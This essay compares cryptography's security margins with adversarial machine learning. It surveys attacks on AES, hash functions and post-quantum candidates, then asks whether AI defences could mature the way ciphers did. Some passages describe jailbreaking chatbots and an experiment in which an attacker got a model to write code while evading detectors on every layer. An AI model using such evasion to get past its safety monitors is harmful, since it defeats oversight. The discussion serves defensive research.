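The security margin is the gap between the best known attack on a design and an attack that would matter in practice. One way cryptographers track it is by attacking versions of the design with fewer rounds. When NIST chose Rijndael as the AES, the best attacks on the 128-bit version reached seven of its ten rounds. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) says that getting past seven rounds had been one of the hardest problems in the field for more than a decade.

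"Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES" (2011) presented the first attack that recovers a key from all ten rounds of AES-128 faster than trying every key. It takes 2^126.1 operations instead of 2^128, which is about 3.7 times faster, and later versions have improved on it only slightly. A computer that made 10^18 attempts per second would still need almost three trillion years. The Register (2011) reported the cipher as "broken" and added an explanation after receiving many angry letters. Cryptographers call a cipher broken if any attack on it is faster than trying every key, even if nobody could carry out that attack.

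Between 2010 and 2012, the work needed to attack seven rounds fell from about 2^116 operations to 2^99, a factor of more than 100,000, but this progress did not lead to an eight-round attack requiring similar work. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos had improved an attack on AES reduced to seven rounds. That attack needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts. After a quarter of a century, these attacks still fall three rounds short of the full cipher.

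The margin depends on what the attacker can do. *Related-key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256* (Biryukov and Khovratovich, 2009) describes an attack that recovers a 256-bit key with 2^99.5 operations, compared with 2^256 to try every key. The attacker must see the cipher run under several keys that have a known mathematical relation. This shouldn't happen in well-designed systems, which choose keys at random, but it could happen in a system that derives one key from another in a simple way.

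### Security as a game

AES has no proof of computational security. In the early 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali found a way to give a conditional proof of security for public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt but only the owner of a private key can decrypt. They began with an exact definition of security, which cryptographers now usually state as a game.

1. The system creates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
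2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length.
3. The system tosses a coin, encrypts one of the two, and sends back the ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

Blind guessing succeeds half the time. The system is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better. This definition rules out any encryption method that always gives the same ciphertext for the same message, since the attacker could encrypt both messages and compare.

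Their own method encrypts one bit at a time. In a simplified version, the public key is N = p × q, where p and q are secret primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The sender picks a random r, computes r² for a 0 or −r² for a 1, and sends the remainder after dividing by N. With N = 7 × 11 = 77 and r = 2, a 0 becomes 4 and a 1 becomes −4, or 73. The key's owner divides 73 by 7 and gets a remainder of 3. Squares can leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4, so the bit must be 1. When N has hundreds of digits, no one knows a fast way to tell r² from −r² without the factors.

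The proof is a reduction, which turns any successful attacker into a solver for a problem that people believe is hard. Suppose an attacker wins the game 60% of the time. To test whether a number z is a square, the solver passes z to the attacker as a ciphertext. It can repeat the test after multiplying z by a fresh random square, which disguises z without changing the hidden bit. The solver then compares the attacker's many answers with its answers on ciphertexts the solver made, and so finds out almost for certain whether z is a square. If no efficient program can do that, no efficient attacker wins the game.

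Cryptanalysts can then study one simple mathematical problem instead of every possible attack on the system. But a proof of this kind can fail in practice if the problem turns out to be easy or if the game leaves out something real attackers can do. In the example above, anyone can multiply 73 by −1 to get 4 and so flip the hidden bit without reading it. The game doesn't cover this because its attacker only tries to read messages. Cryptographers later added a stronger game in which the attacker can also have other ciphertexts decrypted. Daniel Bleichenbacher showed why this mattered in 1998, when he decrypted a protected session by sending web servers about a million altered ciphertexts and using their error messages.

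### Knapsacks and hash functions

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based a public-key cipher on the knapsack problem, the problem of finding which numbers from a list add up to a given total. It is hard in general, but easy for a list such as 2, 3, 7, 15, where each number exceeds the sum of those before it. The recipient hides an easy list by multiplying every number by a secret factor and keeping the remainder after division by a secret modulus. With factor 17 and modulus 31, the list becomes 3, 20, 26, 7. A sender encrypts the bits 1011 as 3 + 26 + 7 = 36. The recipient undoes the multiplication, gets 24, and finds that this equals 15 + 7 + 2.

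Shamir broke the basic Merkle-Hellman scheme in 1982. An attacker can use any factor and modulus that turn the public list into an easy one, not just the owner's pair, and Shamir found a fast way to compute such a pair. The general knapsack problem is still hard, but Merkle and Hellman had no reduction from it to their disguised lists, so its difficulty gave no assurance that those lists were hard to solve.

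Hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint, failed more gradually. A digital signature is usually computed from the fingerprint, so an attacker who finds two files with the same fingerprint, called a collision, can get a signature on one and attach it to the other. Finding a collision by blind search takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for an n-bit fingerprint, or 2^64 for the 128-bit MD5.

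MD5 had a reduction, a proof that any collision in the full function would imply one in its core building block. Researchers then found collisions in the building block, most notably Hans Dobbertin in 1996, so the proof no longer gave any assurance, although no one had yet found a collision in the full function. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced one in 2004, but many systems kept using MD5. In 2008 researchers used MD5 collisions to forge a credential that would have let them impersonate any secure website, and in 2012 investigators found that the Flame spyware had faked a Microsoft signature in a similar way.

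Finding two different documents with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, a US standard with 160-bit fingerprints, should have required 2^80 attempts. In 2005, Wang and colleagues described an attack that needed 2^69. In 2017, a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published two such documents, found after about 2^63 computations. Users had twelve years between the two results to switch, and NIST used part of that time to run another open competition, which produced SHA-3.

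### Two candidates broken in 2022

A large quantum computer could break the public-key methods that protect most internet traffic, so NIST began looking for replacements in 2016. In 2022, after more than four years of public review, researchers broke two of the leading candidates on ordinary computers.

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of the three signature finalists. Its security relied on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations at once. An earlier paper by Beullens noted that nobody had found a new attack on Rainbow since 2008, though understanding of the old ones had improved. Beullens (2022) then recovered a secret key for its lowest security level in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

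SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key, grew out of a 2011 design based on secret paths between elliptic curves, which many older systems also use. NIST advanced it to a fourth round on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) presented an attack that now takes about ten minutes on one processor core at the lowest security level. Higher levels did not help much, as the original code broke the highest one in about 20 hours, according to *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022).

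Until then, SIKE's security margin had looked very large. In a later presentation, Castryck and Decru estimated that the best general attack before theirs took about the fourth root of p steps, where p is a public number. In the smallest version of SIKE, p has 434 bits, so that attack would take about 2^108 steps. Their own attack avoided this search by using extra points that the two parties publish so that their paths meet, together with a theorem about curves that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. David Jao, one of SIKE's inventors, took some comfort in the timing, saying "at least it got broken now" in Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022).

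### Post-quantum standards in 2026

NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), a page last updated in June 2026, lists three standards finished in August 2024. ML-KEM establishes shared keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce signatures. A fourth standard, based on the signature scheme Falcon, was still in development. In March 2025 NIST also selected HQC, which establishes shared keys using different mathematics from ML-KEM.

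Most of the traffic Cloudflare handles already uses ML-KEM, according to the company's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms*. In October 2026 NIST finalised its timetable for retiring the older public-key methods. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains that anyone who still uses these methods after 2030 must accept the risk themselves, and that NIST standards will not allow the methods after 2035.

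NIST is also reviewing more signature schemes, because ML-DSA and Falcon both depend on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions with extra algebraic patterns that keep keys short. NIST had cut forty candidates to nine by May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Advances 9 PQC Algorithms for Third Review*. One of the nine, HAWK, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July, Anthropic reported that Mythos had halved HAWK's key strength in 60 hours. Cryptographers count strength in bits, so halving it would cut an attack from 2^128 steps to 2^64. HAWK's designers withdrew it, according to Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm*. Larger keys could have repaired HAWK but would have made it less efficient than its competitors.

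On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its running time grows much more slowly than that of earlier attacks as one measure of lattice size increases. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) explains that the standards keep this measure fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more blocks of that size. At that size, even 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking the weakest versions. Unlike the SIKE attack, which was fast both in theory and on a laptop, this one is fast only for lattices far larger than anyone uses.

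Anthropic nevertheless lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the company calling the result "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future". MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, expects improvements soon but recommends continuing the switch to the new standards. Delay would leave people using older methods that a far smaller quantum computer could break.

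### What public scrutiny missed

Before people trusted AES, its designers had published everything, rivals had attacked it for two years, and NIST had explained its choice. Rainbow and SIKE went through a similar process, and so did HAWK up to its third round. All three still had faults, so these practices don't guarantee a sound design, but they did expose each fault before NIST had issued a standard.

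Many people have attacked AES and published a long series of small improvements that all stop at about the same point. The lack of new attacks on Rainbow after 2008 could have meant that it was strong or that few people were trying to break it. SIKE was broken using mathematics that most cryptographers did not know, so counting the steps of earlier attacks did not reveal the weakness. A security margin is good evidence that a design will withstand gradual progress, but much weaker evidence that it will withstand a new idea, especially if the design is young.

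Public analysis also can't make people act on its findings, as the continued use of MD5 showed, or prevent software mistakes. In 2006, a faulty change to the Debian operating system left its random number generator with only 32,768 possible starting points, so attackers could list the keys it produced, no matter how strong the cipher was.

Cryptographers now plan for some trusted designs to fail. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, the review group recommends systems whose algorithms can be replaced quickly, and hybrids that combine methods with different mathematical foundations. A typical hybrid creates one secret with elliptic curves and another with ML-KEM, then hashes them together to make the session key. An attacker who breaks only one method still lacks the other secret needed to compute the key.

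## How far does the comparison with cryptography hold?

Cryptographers took 135 years to get from Kasiski's attack on the Vigenère cipher to the cipher that became AES. If machine learning is on a similar path, a decade of broken defences looks unremarkable. Several people who know both fields disagree about whether the paths are similar.

### Cryptography in the 1990s, or before Shannon?

Schneier is the most hopeful. In his essay on Schneier on Security, first published in 2020, he expected the science to settle as it had for ciphers, and attacks on the products of companies such as Google and Tesla to stop being the norm. That had not happened by 2026, when ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) still fooled commercial chatbots. Schneier also warned that "this analogy only goes so far", because he considers machine learning much less mathematically sound than cryptography.

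In a 2019 talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini asked "Are we crypto in the 90's?" and answered "Maybe not", claiming that the field was "crypto pre-Shannon". Shannon gave cryptographers a definition of security that they could prove a system met. On this view, machine learning researchers are still building and breaking defences without an exact goal.

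One of Carlini's reasons was apparently that two changes of equal measured size need not matter equally to a person. He showed a picture with two altered copies, each at an ℓ2 distance of 75 from the original. Another reason involved a scale of attack success, explained below. In 2021, he added in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning* that models also fail on unintentional changes, such as ordinary differences between collections of photographs.

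In his 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, he said that cryptographers had needed less than six years to reach AES, which he called "basically perfect", while after more than six years machine learning researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. The comparison is a little unfair, because DES had been a public target since 1977. Counted from then, the work behind Rijndael, the cipher that became AES, took about 21 years. Adversarial machine learning, counted from 2013, would reach that age in 2034.

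Carlini gave a similar figure of 20 years in Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview from early 2025. He thought machine learning might also reach robust designs by repeated attack and repair, but expected this to be harder. His median prediction was that models would stay about as vulnerable as they were. He called comparisons between fields "fraught", since the differences probably outnumber the similarities.

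Goodfellow and Papernot, in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017), noted that the defender has the advantage in cryptography, while in physical conflict it is much easier to build a nuclear bomb than a city that can withstand one. They did not know which case machine learning would resemble. David Evans, a computer security professor at the University of Virginia, compared the field with alchemy in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (2018). He pointed out that alchemists had a testable goal, an established theory and methodical experiments. They never made gold, though their work led to chemistry. If he is right, careful experiments and a clear benchmark don't guarantee that a field will reach its goal.

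### A scale of attack success

Evans also compared the fields by how often an attack should succeed against a good defence. In his slides, Carlini credits Evans and adds the point at which researchers in each field consider a defence broken.

| Field | Attacker's chance of success | Broken at |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^−128 | 2^−127 |
| System security | 2^−32 (1 in 4 billion) | 2^−20 (1 in a million) |
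| Machine learning | 2^−1 (1 in 2) | 2^0 (always) |

The chance of guessing a 128-bit key at the first try is 2^-128. An attack that doubles this chance is useless in practice, but Carlini explains in an interview that it worries cryptographers immediately because attacks only get better. In machine learning, however, a defence can still be well regarded if it stops half of the attacks.

Results from earlier sections fit the last row fairly well. Attacks fool the record CIFAR-10 network on 26% of pictures, or about 2^−1.9. The best figure in 2018 was 56%, or 2^−0.8, so six years of work roughly halved the attack success rate. The 4.4% success rate against Anthropic's early classifiers is about 2^−4.5.

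The scale is only a rough guide because it mixes different kinds of probability. An attack's chance of success against a cipher comes from the random key and is the same for every message. Against a classifier, it is the share of pictures on which the attack works, and the attacker may be free to choose the picture.

Part of the gap also comes from mistakes that classifiers make without any attack. The best ordinary classifiers get about 0.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, or 2^−7.6, and an attacker can submit one of those. No defence can reach 2^−20 on this task unless the error rate on unaltered pictures falls that low too.

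### Why testing cannot close the gap

Suppose a defence fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failure in N trials is (1 − p)^N. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, testers need this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

To support a failure rate below 2^−20, the threshold at which a defence counts as broken in system security, evaluators need about 3.1 million trials without a failure. They need about 13 billion for 2^−32 and about 10^39 for 2^−128. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so even a perfect score on it would only support a failure rate below about 1 in 3,300.

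This confidence applies only to the attacks that the testers sampled. The original attack on defensive distillation almost always failed, and three million more trials of it would not have revealed that a few small changes would make it succeed. Cryptographers face the same problem. They calculate how well a cipher resists known kinds of attack and let experts look for new ones, rather than relying on sampling.

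### What counts as a break

Cryptographers can define a break precisely enough for a program to check it. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) asked language models to attack 191 ciphers, hash functions and other designs. Each attack had to win a formal game against a program that held the secrets, then win again with new random secrets. AutoAdvExBench, a similar benchmark for image defences, needed an arbitrary threshold for success, set at half the image model's normal accuracy. Carlini and Tramèr worked on both benchmarks.

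Evans (2019), in *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains why it is hard to say exactly which inputs are adversarial. An adversarial example is meant to be a nearby input that the model labels incorrectly. Checking this requires the true label of every nearby input, and anyone who could compute those labels would not need the classifier. Perturbation budgets avoid the problem by assuming that no allowed change alters the true label, but this isn't quite true even for a budget of 8/255.

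Some tasks do allow an exact test of whether an attack succeeded. In his 2018 talk, Evans described altering malicious PDF files to get them past a detector. His team opened each altered file in an isolated copy of Adobe Reader to see whether it still behaved maliciously. The attack succeeded if it did and the detector classified the file as harmless, no matter how much the file had changed. Inserting a single page element was enough to make the attack succeed for 162 of 500 files.

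Adversarial machine learning therefore lacks definitions partly because it is young, and researchers are working on them. For instance, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) formally defines two kinds of defence in the style of a cryptographic protocol. But the difficulty of defining success looks permanent where it depends on what a person sees in a picture or considers harmful in a text.

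"Pre-Shannon" is too harsh for the narrow problem of defending against norm-bounded perturbations. That problem already has an exact definition of robustness, and randomized smoothing provably meets it. Carlini seemed to recognise this progress in 2022, when he named certified robustness on ImageNet as the result that surprised him most.

### A key gives less protection

Kerckhoffs's principle lets a defender keep a small secret. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) applied this idea in an image defence that uses a transformation dependent on a secret key. The paper reported that the defence worked against the best-known attacks when the attacker had only partial knowledge of the system.

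A secret key protects a classifier less than it protects a cipher. Two copies of AES with different keys give unrelated outputs for the same message, so practising on one doesn't help an attacker read messages from the other. But two classifiers with different keys must both label a cat as a cat, so they have to learn much the same patterns, and an adversarial example built on one may well fool the other. The attacker can also be an ordinary customer, who can have the system run its secret procedure on request. More research won't change either fact, since both follow from what people use classifiers for.

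A key can still slow an attacker down, especially if the defender changes it often. But a defence can't rely on the key alone for its security the way AES does.

### A function that has to fit data

Rijndael's designers could choose almost any operations that a user with the key could reverse, and they chose ones that made the cipher's resistance easy to calculate. If an attack had exposed a weak component, they could have replaced it without making the cipher less useful.

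Training an image classifier adjusts millions of weights to fit photographs, and nobody can remove a weakness by replacing one part with another whose effect is known. Carlini's main reason for expecting machine learning to be harder than cryptography is that a model has to be useful first and robust second, while a cipher only has to resist attack.

Ciphers and classifiers also need nearly opposite behaviour. In a good cipher, changing one bit of the message scrambles the whole output. A robust classifier has to ignore thousands of small changes and still react to the few that turn one object into another. Designers can choose some parts of a network because they are easy to analyse, such as the orthogonal layers in LipNeXt. But those networks still have to learn the labels from data, and their certified accuracy is modest. This difference from ciphers looks permanent for any system that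 learns its task from examples.

### The price of a margin

In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, Schneier (2026) describes the defender's great advantage in cryptography, where adding one bit to the key slightly increases the user's work but doubles the attacker's.

Extra rounds can add even more security for the computation they require. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best attacks on AES take about 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. Going from six rounds to seven multiplies the attacker's work by 2^60, or about a billion billion, while one round is about a tenth of the user's computation in ten-round AES. Not every designer chooses a large margin, though. The best attack on Present-80, a cipher for small devices, reaches 29 of its 31 rounds, but it is still too slow to run.

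Adversarial training offers nothing comparable. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that roughly a billion times more computation would reduce the attacker's success rate on CIFAR-10 only from 26% to 10%.

Stacking several defences might seem an easier way to build a margin. Carlini points out in the interview that block ciphers get their strength from many layers, none of which would be enough alone. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, describes an experiment in which an attacker made a model write database code without triggering a detector on one of the model's layers. When every layer had a detector, the attacker could still evade them all, but the code became useless.

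That is encouraging, but layers of detectors don't multiply the attacker's work as reliably as cipher rounds do. Two independent filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. But an attacker who knows about both can search for inputs that both miss, as Carlini and Wagner did with image detectors. Each filter also blocks some harmless requests.

Nobody has proved that learned models can't have a security margin that adds little overhead, so this difference could exist because adversarial machine learning is the younger field. There is little sign of such a margin so far, but this is probably the most important difference to watch, because such a margin would make up for many of the others.

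### Hardness assumptions

Defences in adversarial machine learning don't rest on a hardness assumption, such as the difficulty of factoring, but neither does AES, so the lack of one matters less than it might seem. Carlini would prefer a defence that someone can explain, but would accept one that worked without an explanation.

*A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) tried to base a defence on an assumption. The attacker is limited to a few rounds of queries, which rules out attacks that adapt over tens of thousands of them. For a single round, the proof shows that the error rate under attack approaches twice the ordinary error rate as the number of labels grows. The researchers supported their assumption by testing it against two gradient attacks on CIFAR-10.

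A model with 5% ordinary error would then have about 10% error under attack. That would be an excellent result for an image classifier, but it is only 2^−3.3 on Evans's scale. The assumption was also new, while mathematicians have been trying to factor numbers for centuries. Confidence in the assumption could grow with time, but the error under attack is harder to reduce because the guarantee starts from the model's ordinary error.

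### Is software security a better model?

Ordinary software has never been as reliable as a good cipher. Schneier calls computer security an arms race in which the advantage can shift overnight, and considers its defences inherently fragile. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) compares machine learning with computer security. No real system is perfectly secure, so the aim is to make attacks harder and to balance the cost of protection against the value of what it protects.

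This comparison suits deployed models well. Companies already measure how many hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak, update their filters after each discovery and limit what a fooled agent can do. Carlini expects such limits to be necessary in the near term. He compares them to a company's rule that a second person must approve every code change, because anyone can make a mistake. In another of his examples, the program that runs a web agent blocks anything the agent tries to type into a password field. This rule applies whatever an attacker persuades the model to do, though it might miss a password field built in an unusual way.

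Schneier's essay adds that attackers usually take the easiest route. Someone who breaks into the computer that runs an image classifier can swap the labels "gun" and "turtle", which adversarial training cannot prevent.

The comparison is too generous in one respect, because a model's weakness can be harder to fix than a software fault. A programmer can often find the faulty line, correct it and check that the fault is gone. Developers have even removed whole classes of fault, such as SQL injection in programs that use parameterised queries. A model's weakness is spread over its weights, and retraining may only move it, as KataGo's developers found.

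Attacks on models may also spread more easily. Schneier notes that hackers generally have to break into computers one at a time, while an attack on a model uses the system much as its makers intended and could scale better. A jailbreak that works on a popular chatbot can work for everyone who copies it. But a company that hosts its own model can update it for every user at once.

Software security therefore seems the better guide to running a product, because it doesn't require a model that never fails. It is less useful as a research goal. Security engineers can rely on encryption while they deal with the faults around it, but they can't yet rely on a learned model in the same way.

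### What machine learning could borrow

Fluri and colleagues collected 183 candidates from four public NIST competitions and counted 47 with known practical breaks. All 47 except SIKE left the competitions in the first or second round. (Rainbow, which was broken in the third round, is evidently not among them.) About a quarter of the designs were therefore broken, even though specialists had written them. The true share is higher, since language models broke the full-strength versions of 6 to 12 more, depending on the model.

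Contests for image defences have been less informative. In the best known, at the NIPS machine learning conference in 2017, the organisers ran submitted attacks against submitted defences. Random resizing and padding came second among the defences, but a few months later Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0%. The contest's attackers could not tailor their programs to a particular defence, so the ranking measured resistance to general attacks. Mądry and colleagues had more success with an open challenge to attack their handwritten-digit network, whose reported accuracy has largely held up.

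A useful contest for learned models would work like the AES competition. Organisers would publish the defences first, then give attackers a long time to adapt their attacks to them. The contests for language models came closer to this because participants could adjust their attacks to the target.

Cryptographers use reduced-round ciphers to measure how far an attack is from breaking the full cipher. Small perturbation budgets and small images play a similar role in machine learning, and the narrow, formal problems that Rando and colleagues call for would add more simplified targets. But machine learning has no parameter like the number of rounds that can be increased step by step to get from CIFAR-10 to a chatbot, so success on the simple problem doesn't show how much work remains on the real one.

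Simplification can go wrong in cryptography too. Fluri and colleagues used a language model to weaken designs that had no standard reduced version, and some of the weakened designs contained accidental faults that other models exploited. They also warn that an attack on a weakened design may not carry over to the full one. In a 2022 talk, Carlini asked who the adversary was in much of adversarial machine learning research, and he wanted more work on practical systems.

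Carlini's 2021 slides quote a reviewer who called the technical part of the study of thirteen defences "not novel" because its attacks used existing techniques. Such criticism discourages useful work, since the ease of the attacks was the main finding. In the interview, Carlini says that papers he co-wrote have probably broken more image defences than everyone else's combined. A field that depends so heavily on one person will leave most of its defences untested. The AES competition spread this work among the entrants, who attacked each other's ciphers.

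Journals and conferences could publish short reports of broken defences, whether or not the attack method is new. Automated attackers could do some of the routine testing, though their failure to break a defence is still only weak evidence that it is robust.

Cryptography adopts new designs slowly. NIST took more than four years to turn its call for a new cipher into a standard. In adversarial machine learning, Carlini says that he broke an image defence published at a leading security conference in only an hour or two. The defence's softmax produced gradients of exactly zero, much like defensive distillation eight years earlier. A waiting period with independent testing would probably have caught this flaw before anyone relied on the defence.

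Long public testing before release is harder for commercial models than for ciphers. AES has stayed the same for a quarter of a century, but a chatbot that spent four years under public attack would be obsolete before its release. Developers could instead keep one training or filtering method fixed over several generations of models, so that outsiders can study it. Each new model would still need its own tests, because a method that worked on earlier models may fail on it.
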